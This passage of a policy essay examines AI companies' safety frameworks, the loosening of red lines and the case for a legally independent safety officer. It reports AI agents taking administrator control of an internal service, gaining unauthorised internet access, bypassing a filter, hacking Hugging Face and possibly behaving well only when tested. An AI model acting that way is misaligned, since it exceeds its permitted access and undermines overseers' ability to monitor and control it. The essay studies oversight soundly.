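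Nobody asked the safety board to review the test, so there was no decision to overrule. Microsoft had the model and could run it on its own service, which meant the board could veto the test only if Microsoft's staff submitted it. A technical lock that kept the model from reaching users without a recorded approval would have been harder to bypass. The companies could reasonably have exempted small, low-risk tests, but they needed to write that exemption beforehand so that each team didn't decide for itself whether its test was small enough.

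The India test is separate from a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

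Murati described a false assurance, which does not establish that the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. But Piedmont Exedra reports that the lawyer presented this as an assumption to an expert witness, David Schizer, whose role was not to determine the facts. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened.

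### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also keep its approval process and argue that a rule does not apply. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had omitted safeguards that the framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

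According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

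This interpretation has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to sabotage anything. But it made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no definitive way to measure. The company relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including its Safety Advisory Group's, and treated the safeguards as unnecessary when these did not show such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the autonomy was absent, since its previous, less advanced model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. As at Thiokol, the result depended on which side had to prove its case.

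Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI could have clarified it before it had a finished model whose launch depended on the answer. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to write clearly. A company that interprets its own safety framework has less reason to do so, because vague wording leaves it more choices later.

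The dispute had legal consequences because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties that can run into millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remained unproven.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

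In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to do so regardless of what competitors did. It separates the measures Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and introduces a public roadmap for safety work and regular reports on risk.

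Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous enough to cross a threshold, and governments had not introduced the rules the company had hoped for. Some of the security measures in the old policy also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Finally, if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped would find it harder to do useful safety research.

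The last argument is the most important, and it may be correct. A company that pauses alone could lose influence without making anyone safer, and withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping one on paper that the company no longer expects to honour. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead. A pledge that applies only when pausing is easy adds little to what the company would do anyway.

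The change also had a precedent in an earlier version of the policy, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors, and its narrower framework

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

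These conditions are better than an unwritten exception, but they still allow protections to decline gradually. If a competitor's protections are much weaker, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be the safer of the two. The test of overall risk is also less strict than it sounds when several companies apply it separately. Suppose five developers each add an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe, and each considers its own contribution too small to matter. The combined chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

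In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, it largely covers models released to outsiders, while the *Preparedness Framework* also applies to models used only inside the company. The new document says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its assessments.

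OpenAI's stricter commitments in the *Preparedness Framework* remained in effect, but Not For Private Gain points out that SB 53's penalties apply to breaches of the newer document. An awkward side effect of making voluntary promises enforceable is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### Astra and the missing safeguards

The framework was incomplete when OpenAI needed it for Astra. The April 2025 version did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. If a model got there first, the framework required OpenAI to halt its further development until the safeguards were specified. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without updating the document, and describes the company's protections as "improvised at the moment of need".

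OpenAI did respond to the problem. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. OpenAI had adopted detailed controls before the launch, and in its own tests Astra did not try to compromise the surrounding security systems, while an earlier model without production safeguards tried to do so in 56% of tests. But OpenAI chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient when the model was already finished and awaiting release. If it had written even a rough version of them in 2025, the model's commercial value would have had less chance to influence the standard.

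### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that staff had several chances to stop the tests that led to the July 2026 break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

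On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had identified and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

The June advice was more understandable than it looks in hindsight. The evaluation asked agents to find and exploit security flaws, so suspicious network activity could have looked like part of the test. Stopping would also have interrupted research that OpenAI needed to choose safeguards. But this is how deviance becomes normal, because people stop being alarmed by signs they expect to see. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

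Normalisation is only part of the explanation, because some decision-makers didn't know about the earlier warnings. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

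The 7 July restart is harder to defend. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a system they were supposed to use only for installing software. Its staff repaired the known weaknesses, but the agents that had found them could look for others. A stricter rule would have required someone to explain why the agents had behaved this way, and to test whether they would do it again, before approving a restart. OpenAI's account of these days does not name who approved the restart.

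The public depends on OpenAI for most of this history. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The May warning, the June advice and the decisions of 5 and 6 July were therefore outside the scope of their review.

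OpenAI published these unflattering details itself. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have". OpenAI (2026) also announced in July that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The public still doesn't know whether the committee heard about any of the warnings before the break-in.

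### Why the pauses happened

After the break-in, OpenAI accepted delays that its staff had not thought necessary in June. It paused training, isolated the model mainly responsible, and moved staff to safety and security work. Constantin reports that the new monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power. OpenAI says the safety work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

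OpenAI announced a broader pause in training in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month. These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns.

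Several things probably made the pauses easier than stopping the evaluation in June. The break-in had a victim outside the company, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to the police before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI's managers could no longer treat the agents' behaviour as an internal technical problem. The managers also ordered the pauses themselves, so as far as the public record shows, nobody had to overrule them. And when Astra approached the Critical level, they had a reason to stop that they had already written into the framework.

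OpenAI's competitors were in trouble too. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and in August it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI therefore had less reason to worry about being overtaken. Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge, which shows that a company can pause without a pledge. A pledge probably matters more before an accident, when managers have less reason to stop.

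One of OpenAI's reforms would help at that earlier stage. Responders to the most severe monitoring alerts must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the burden of proof returns to the people who want to continue. If the alert on 27 June had counted as that severe, staff would have had to show that the agents' activity was harmless. The rule still depends on people stopping a run promptly once they start reviewing it, which OpenAI's staff did not do in the incident it disclosed in September. OpenAI is working on software that would stop evaluations if nobody responds.

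### Telling learning from erosion

Refusing to change any red line would be a mistake. Companies wrote the first safety frameworks in 2023 with little experience of the systems they were regulating. Some of their thresholds will have been too strict, some too lenient, and others based on tests that measured the wrong thing. A company that can't correct a bad rule is more likely to ignore it, and people who see one rule ignored may take the others less seriously.

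Probability theory offers a rough check on whether a series of changes reflects learning. Let *T*ₙ be the level of risk at which a company will stop, after its *n*th revision of the rule. If the company sets it by using everything it knows at the time, its expected next value is the current one:

E[*T*ₙ₊₁ | what is known now] = *T*ₙ.

A company that expects future evidence to justify a looser rule should loosen it now. Honest revisions should therefore be unpredictable, sometimes making the rule stricter and sometimes looser. If each revision is equally likely to tighten or loosen the rule, the chance that five in a row loosen it is 1/32, or about 3%.

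This check can only raise suspicion. Many small relaxations and one large tightening can also average out to zero, and the company's circumstances may change as well as its evidence. To judge a single change, it helps to ask when it happened, who approved it, whether the company published its reasons, and whether the change favoured a release that was already waiting.

The table shows how they apply to five cases. In the one new case, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to Claude Opus 4 on 14 May 2025, so that it no longer covered some attacks by insiders, and released the model eight days later.

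| Change | Timing | Who approved it | Published reasons | Favoured a pending release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's reversal, 1986 | The night before the launch | Four Thiokol managers, after pressure from NASA | None before the launch | Yes |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, 2025 | Eight days before the release | The board, under the policy's own rules | A short entry in a list of changes | Yes |
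| OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Published with the model | Not disclosed | A statement in the model's safety report | Yes |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Not tied to an announced release | The board, under the policy's own rules | Extensive | No single release, but it makes later ones easier |
| OpenAI's new controls for Astra, 2026 | After OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical | Not disclosed | Two public announcements | The controls delayed Astra, then helped justify its release |

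Thiokol's reversal does badly on all four questions. Anthropic's version 3.0 does much better, although it dropped the most important of the five promises. A company can follow a careful process and still make a bad change, so the questions can't replace an argument about whether the new rule is safe enough. They are most useful to a director who lacks the technical knowledge to settle that argument and needs to know when to distrust management's answer.

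Timing is the easiest of these to control. A company could apply a stricter rule immediately, but apply a looser one only to models it has not yet started testing. Weakening a threshold would then not help the current launch. If the old rule was clearly mistaken, the board committee could grant an exception and publish its reasons before the release. This timing rule would sometimes delay a safe model, but it would have forced OpenAI to decide what its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex meant before anyone knew which answer would help the launch.

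## What legal independence would give a safety officer

A rule about when a company may loosen its red lines needs someone inside the company to enforce it. The safety officer is the obvious candidate, but at the leading AI companies the officer's job and powers rest on company policy, which management can rewrite. In several older industries, comparable positions are established by law. People call all these officers independent, but their powers differ so much that promising an "independent" safety officer would not make clear what the officer could do.

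### What independence consists of

Statutory independence means that the law sets rules on a safety officer's appointment, removal, pay, instructions and access to information, and management cannot change them. Each rule blocks a different way of controlling her. An executive who chooses the officer can pick somebody agreeable. If he didn't choose her, he may still be able to dismiss her after her first refusal. If the law forbids that, he can deny her a pay rise, or cut her budget so that she has nobody to run her tests. He can also tell her to assess only misuse by customers, which leaves out what AI agents do inside the company, or let her assess anything but withhold the worst results from her.

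An officer with all these protections may still have no more than a right to be heard. Whether her refusal binds the company is a separate matter, and extending the earlier model of a case reviewer's choice shows why she needs both. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to the model being unsafe, *L* the cost, as she sees it, of releasing an unsafe model, and *D* the cost of stopping a safe one. Let *b* be the probability that her refusal actually stops the release, *r* the probability that refusing costs her the job, and *W* what she would lose with it. She does better by refusing only if

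*b* × [*q* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *D*] > *r* × *W*.

Suppose the part in square brackets is worth 10 to her and her job is worth 100. If refusing carries a 20% risk of dismissal, the right-hand side is 20, and she will approve the model even if her veto is certain to work. If a law cuts that risk to 2%, the right-hand side falls to 2, and she will refuse as long as her refusal has more than a 20% chance of stopping the release. But if management ignores nine refusals in ten, *b* is 0.1, the left-hand side is 1, and she will approve despite the legal protection. Some people would refuse on principle regardless of these numbers, but a company can't assume its safety officer is one of them.

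### Four existing offices

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who advises on the use of personal data and monitors compliance. EU medicines law requires every manufacturer to have a Qualified Person, who certifies each batch before it goes on sale. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 38a-1 requires investment funds to have a chief compliance officer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees certify aircraft on its behalf.

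| | Data protection officer | Qualified Person | Fund compliance officer | Boeing's certifying employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The organisation | The manufacturer, from people with legally required qualifications | The fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors | Boeing, but the FAA must approve new ones |
| Who can remove | The organisation, but not for doing the job | The manufacturer, which must tell the regulator | Only the board, including a majority of its independent directors | Boeing, but not as a reprisal; the FAA can also withdraw its approval |
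| Pay and budget | The organisation sets pay and must provide resources | The manufacturer sets pay and must provide facilities | The board, including a majority of its independent directors, approves pay | Boeing sets pay but may not use it for reprisals |
| Instructions | None allowed about the officer's tasks | No general ban | Nobody at the fund or its manager may coerce or mislead the officer | Boeing may not interfere with certification |
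| Access | Personal data and how the organisation uses it | Whatever certifying the batch requires | A private meeting with independent directors at least once a year | Free contact with the FAA |
| Does a refusal bind? | No | Yes | No | Yes, for approvals given on the FAA's behalf |

The data protection officer has the best-known guarantee of independence. Under the GDPR, an organisation may not tell her how to do her job or penalise her for doing it, and she reports directly to the highest level of management (GDPR.eu, *Art. 38 GDPR Position of the data protection officer*). These rules protect her from some of the pressure a safety officer faces, but management can still reject her advice.

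Still, management can't leave her out. Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that an organisation must ask for her advice when it assesses a risky use of data, and faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover if it fails to involve her properly. Helbing recommends that a new use of data start only after she has had time to review it. That would delay the new use briefly, but the organisation could then go ahead over her objection.

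In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a German data protection officer who also chaired his employer's works council. The court held that member states may go further than the GDPR and require a good reason for any dismissal, even one unrelated to the officer's work, provided that this doesn't keep an unsuitable officer in the job. It also held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. By that test, a person who directs an AI company's research should not also approve its models. Anthropic's choice of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 would probably fail the test.

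The Qualified Person has the power that the data protection officer lacks. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, no batch of medicine goes on sale until she certifies that the manufacturer made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. If she does nothing, the batch stays in the warehouse, so the people who want to sell it have to satisfy her. Her task is also fairly narrow, because a regulator has already approved the medicine and its specification. But the directive gives her no special protection from dismissal. A manufacturer that replaces her has to inform the regulator, but it may find a successor who is easier to satisfy.

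Fund compliance officers have the strongest protection against dismissal. The firm that manages the fund usually employs the officer, but it can't remove her from the role unless the fund's board approves, including a majority of the directors who are independent of that firm. The same directors must approve her pay. She gives the board a written report every year and meets the independent directors without management present. However, she has no power under the rule to stop a trade, so if she finds a serious problem, she has to persuade the directors to act.

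None of the four offices was designed for AI, and none would be enough if a legislature copied it unchanged. The data protection officer and the compliance officer are protected but cannot veto a decision, while the Qualified Person can veto one but has little protection. Boeing's certifying employees come closest to both, and their record shows how far the law can protect people who work for the company they are checking.

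### Boeing's certifying employees

The FAA has too few staff to inspect every part of every aircraft, so it delegates some of the work to manufacturers. Groups of Boeing employees check whether aircraft meet federal standards, and their findings count as if the FAA had made them. The federal regulation *Organization Designation Authorization* (eCFR) requires Boeing to give these employees "sufficient authority" and keep other duties from interfering with their work. The FAA can suspend or end the delegation for any reason.

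Pressure on these employees was already a problem before the present law. In August 2020, the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million over the conduct of managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reports allegations that managers harassed people to make them inspect faster, threatened to replace them, and refused to interview a highly qualified manager for a promotion after that manager reported undue pressure. The FAA later announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle the two cases.

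Congress responded to the two 737 MAX crashes with a law in December 2020. The House Transportation Committee's summary, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), lists several protections for certifying employees. The FAA approves each new certifying employee and can withdraw that approval at any time. Supervisors who harass or threaten these employees face civil penalties, and the employees must promptly report any interference they experience or see. Neither Boeing nor the FAA may stop these employees and FAA staff from talking to each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that interference includes giving certifying employees work unrelated to certification.

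The FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024) set out how the agency applied the law. A conflicting duty counted as interference whatever the manager intended, which matters because a manager can overload an employee without mentioning the aircraft. Changing an employee's pay, duties or place of work because she had reported interference, or was considering it, counted as reprisal. Each manufacturer had to survey all its certifying employees anonymously once a year to ask whether they knew of unreported interference. The notice expired in September 2025, but the FAA intended to move its contents into a permanent order, and the statute remains in force.

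The procedure could take 120 days after the company told the FAA about an allegation, which it had to do within two working days. The company had 30 days to investigate and 15 to send its report. An FAA team then had 30 days to propose a response, a second team had 30 to review it, and the first team had 15 to tell the company. An aircraft may wait that long, but an AI company could release a model and start training its successor in the meantime. A legal ban on interference would therefore do little for an AI safety officer unless the release stayed on hold during the investigation.

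In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had created under the same law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the management of these employees. But Boeing still employed the people who were supposed to be able to refuse it, and the panel found that opportunities for retaliation remained, particularly over salaries and the order of layoffs.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The violations included hundreds of breaches of Boeing's quality system, some of them connected with the door plug accident of January 2024. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee had pressured a certifying employee to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The certifying employee had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the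 standards. The FAA did not state in its announcement whether the certifying employee gave in.

Boeing paid the full $3.1 million fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when the FAA told Reuters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the fine inadequate and "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". It was small relative to Boeing's 2024 revenue of about $66.5 billion, with the total for all the violations equal to about 25 minutes of sales. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, which means Congress would have to change the law before the agency could impose a larger fine for the same conduct.

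Other sanctions hurt Boeing more. After the door plug accident, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month and lifted the cap only in October 2025. It also took back the authority to issue final safety certificates for individual aircraft, and announced only in July 2026 that Boeing could again issue them for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to HotNews.ro's *Boeing a plătit o amendă de 3,1 milioane de dolari*. Both measures limited Boeing's deliveries, which the employee applying the pressure had wanted to speed up.

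The 2020 law didn't end interference. It is harder to tell whether the law reduced it, because requiring employees to report pressure can increase the number of known cases even as the pressure declines. In the 2025 case, the employee still reached the right finding, and the FAA learned about the pressure and punished the company.

### What AI laws require inside a company

California's SB 53 has the most direct effect on the American developers. It requires a large developer's published safety framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes, and how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, but that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. SB 53 does not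 require the company to employ a safety officer, and a company that leaves every release to its chief executive can comply by describing that arrangement accurately and following it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have given a safety officer a legal argument against a dangerous launch, though not a veto. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, instead follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

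Developers of the most capable AI models can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another suitable body, and monitoring of those risks to at least one senior executive who is not also responsible for research or product development. This separation resembles the conflict-of-interest rule for data protection officers. The code also asks for adequate staff and money, but it doesn't bar the chief executive from dismissing the monitoring executive or require that executive's consent to a release. Signatories promise not to proceed when they find the risk unacceptable, but the company makes that finding itself. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

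In the United States, the newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It has four layers. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls, receive reports from those responsible for the other three layers, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

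The fourth layer could change several companies. Only OpenAI had a dedicated safety committee with a stated power to halt releases, so the accord commits its competitors to creating something they lacked. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the provisions. Companies are to "empower" the internal team, but the provisions don't protect its members from dismissal or give them the right to refuse a launch. The committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but it has no express power to stop a release until the company has done so. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can appoint its own auditor. Zuckerberg could also still replace the directors on Meta's committee.

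The accord's text acknowledges that lawmakers may later want to turn these steps into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. For now, none of SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU code or the accord creates a safety officer whom management cannot remove and whose refusal blocks a release. The EU code comes closest to making a safety officer independent of the business, and the accord gives the officer a committee to report to. Few companies have created such a role voluntarily. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was 0%.

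### What a statute for AI would contain

A legislature could combine the best parts of the four offices. The law would apply to developers of the most capable models and cover three decisions: releasing a model to outsiders, using it extensively inside the company, and continuing to train it after it reaches a dangerous level of capability. A law that covered only releases would have missed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

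Management could suggest candidates for safety officer, but the board committee would appoint her and a public regulator would confirm that she was qualified. She would serve a single term of, say, five years. Only a majority of the independent directors could remove her early, for misconduct or incapacity, and they would have to give the regulator written reasons beforehand. Her pay would be fixed for the term and would include no shares, bonuses or other reward that depended on launches. With a single term, she would not need to please anyone to be reappointed, though she might still want another job in the industry afterwards.

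The committee would set her budget, including computing power for her own tests. Nobody could tell her what to conclude. She could read test results, monitoring records and relevant internal messages, question any employee, and speak to the regulator without permission. The law would also protect her and her staff from retaliation.

The company could not release a model without the safety officer's certificate, so her refusal would be binding. Until she decided, the model would wait, as a batch of medicine waits for certification. To stop her from delaying a launch by inaction, the law would give her 15 working days to decide after she received a complete file. She would have to explain a refusal in writing, and management couldn't then ask a second officer to sign. The board committee could halt a model she had approved, but it could not release one she had refused.

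An appeal would go to a panel of technical experts at the regulator. The FAA law is a useful precedent because it provides an appeal process for disputes about whether a design complies, and bars the agency's leaders from discussing a dispute with the manufacturer's executives outside that process unless they disclose the conversation publicly. Without a rule like this, a chief executive who lost to the safety officer could call the head of the regulator privately.

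### One contested release

Suppose a company wants to launch a new AI agent on 1 June. The standard approved by the regulator allows an agent to exceed its authority in at most 0.5% of test tasks, and the company must show with 95% confidence that its agent meets this limit. On 11 May the safety officer receives the file, which shows that the agent used somebody else's password three times in 400 simulated tasks.

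Three failures in 400 tests is a rate of 0.75%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.9%, well above the permitted 0.5%. Even 400 tests without a failure would not have been enough, because a company needs about 600 to rule out a rate above 0.5%. On 22 May the officer refuses the certificate and explains why.

The chief executive says the failures came from a badly built test and that a competitor is about to launch. Under company policy alone, he might now ask someone else for a new opinion or reinterpret the threshold, but under the statute he can fix the problem or appeal. He appeals on 25 May, and the model stays on hold. He can't remove the officer for refusing, and if he persuades the committee to cut her budget during the appeal, the regulator will ask why.

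The panel finds on 12 June that the test did cause one of the failures, because it had given the agent the password. That leaves two failures in 399 tasks and an upper limit of about 1.6%, so the panel upholds the refusal. The company then restricts the agent's access to passwords and runs 2,000 new tests, with two failures, which lowers the upper limit to about 0.3%. The officer issues the certificate on 30 June, and the launch is a month late.

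The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble real use. It also assumes that the agent doesn't behave better because it knows it is being tested, which is doubtful for current models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute report that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware it was in a simulation. In that report the model attacked its targets anyway, including some it had described as real, but another model might behave well only while it suspected a test. The officer would therefore need some freedom to refuse a model that had passed every listed test, if she could point to specific evidence that the tests were misleading.

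Emergencies would need different rules. If a copy of the agent started attacking outside systems during the appeal, the officer or her deputy could order an immediate stop without anyone's approval. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the committee or the regulator extended it, which would limit the disruption from a false alarm.

An emergency can also be a reason to release something quickly. Suppose criminals are attacking hospitals and the new agent is unusually good at finding the flaws they exploit. The officer could issue a 14-day certificate for a named group of hospital security teams, with the agent's access to other systems blocked. The company would tell the regulator within a day. It would not need a new certificate to return customers to an earlier version she had already approved, because the law should never make it harder to go back to a safer model.

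### Would an independent officer make good decisions?

The engineers who know most about a model may become guarded around an officer who can stop their launch and whom management can't control. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, people also put less effort into finding things out when they expect a superior to overrule them. A legal right to read documents would only partly replace what the officer might have heard in casual conversation. Boeing's certifying employees had legal powers and worked alongside the engineers they checked, but that closeness also exposed them to pressure. The statute could let the officer's staff sit with the research teams while she reported to the committee, though some information would probably still stop reaching them.

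The officer might also refuse too readily. Everyone will remember if she approves a model that causes a disaster, but few will notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do society nine times as much harm as stopping a safe one. She should then refuse when the probability that the model is unsafe is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If she feels only a tenth of the harm from delay, she will refuse when it is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 9), or about 1.1%, and will block many models she ought to approve.

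Written reasons, deadlines and appeals would all restrain the safety officer. But appeals could also make her too lenient, because management appeals only against refusals, and she could avoid being reversed by approving everything. The committee's power to halt a model she has approved is therefore needed, since nobody would otherwise reverse her for being too lenient.

The lack of objective standards is a more serious problem. The Qualified Person compares a batch with a specification, and Boeing's employees compare an aircraft with federal regulations, but an AI safety officer often has much vaguer criteria. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". A refusal or approval based on such words will look like a personal opinion. My example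 avoided this problem only because I assumed a numerical standard.

Aviation also faces designs its rules did not foresee. Under the 2020 law, the FAA cannot let a manufacturer certify a critical "novel or unusual design feature" until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to it. An AI statute could work similarly. The officer would decide whether the company had run the required tests, met its published thresholds and answered known warnings. If a model posed a danger that no standard covered, she could hold the model while the regulator decided what the standard should be. This would be slow at first, but each decision would make the next one easier.

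Directors might welcome the officer because they could blame her afterwards. The law can prevent the crudest form of this by stating that her certificate doesn't relieve the board of its own duties. But after the 2026 Boeing ruling, appointing an officer and reading her reports could strengthen directors' defence against shareholders' suits without making them any more careful. When she approves a model but warns of a serious risk, the committee should therefore have to record its own reasons for letting the model proceed.

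### An officer or a public regulator

Jackson argues that governments, rather than companies, should assess AI models and decide whether to allow their release. He thinks OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to judge whether its models are safe enough to release. OpenAI cancelled the launch just before a developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expects competitors to take advantage of such sacrifices even if OpenAI keeps making them.

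He identifies a problem that an internal officer can't fix. However independent she is, she can stop only her own employer, so customers may leave a company with a strict officer for one with a lenient officer. A regulator can hold every developer in its jurisdiction to the same standard. It also answers to the public, whereas the officer gets her authority from a board the public did not elect.

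But a regulator can come under pressure too. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on government review of frontier models before their release. According to PPC Land, a draft gave the government 90 days, but the signed version gave it 30. The article cites a consultant's account that Trump postponed signing the stricter draft after the industry objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order. That may mean it was well designed, or that it didn't constrain them much. PPC Land describes its purpose as giving the government "visibility" into powerful models before they reach the public, which is less than the power to refuse them.

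The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the developer if it doesn't comply. But these powers are mostly useful once a model is on the market. A regulator that had to approve every release would need enough skilled staff to understand each model before it became obsolete, and it might struggle to hire them because it would be competing with the companies it regulated. It would have even more trouble following training runs and internal tests from day to day, which is where the July 2026 break-in began.

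The FAA faced a similar shortage and delegated part of its work, which is why Boeing's certifying employees exist. That arrangement drew heavy criticism after the 737 MAX crashes, so it doesn't prove that delegation is safe. Still, the two offices in the table whose refusals bind, the Qualified Person and Boeing's certifying employees, both have the support of a regulator that licenses the company and sets the standard they apply. The two without such support can only advise or report. Four offices are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a company has little reason to obey an employee's refusal unless overriding it would put its licence at risk.

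A legislature could create both a regulator and a legally independent safety officer. The regulator could set the standards, decide appeals and deal with new dangers, while the officer followed the work closely enough to know when to refuse. If the legislature could create only one, the regulator would be the better choice for deciding on public releases, because it could bind every competitor. The officer would be more useful for decisions that outsiders rarely see in time, such as whether to restart an evaluation two days after an agent has taken control of a company server.

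## Protection for people who refuse to sign or who report

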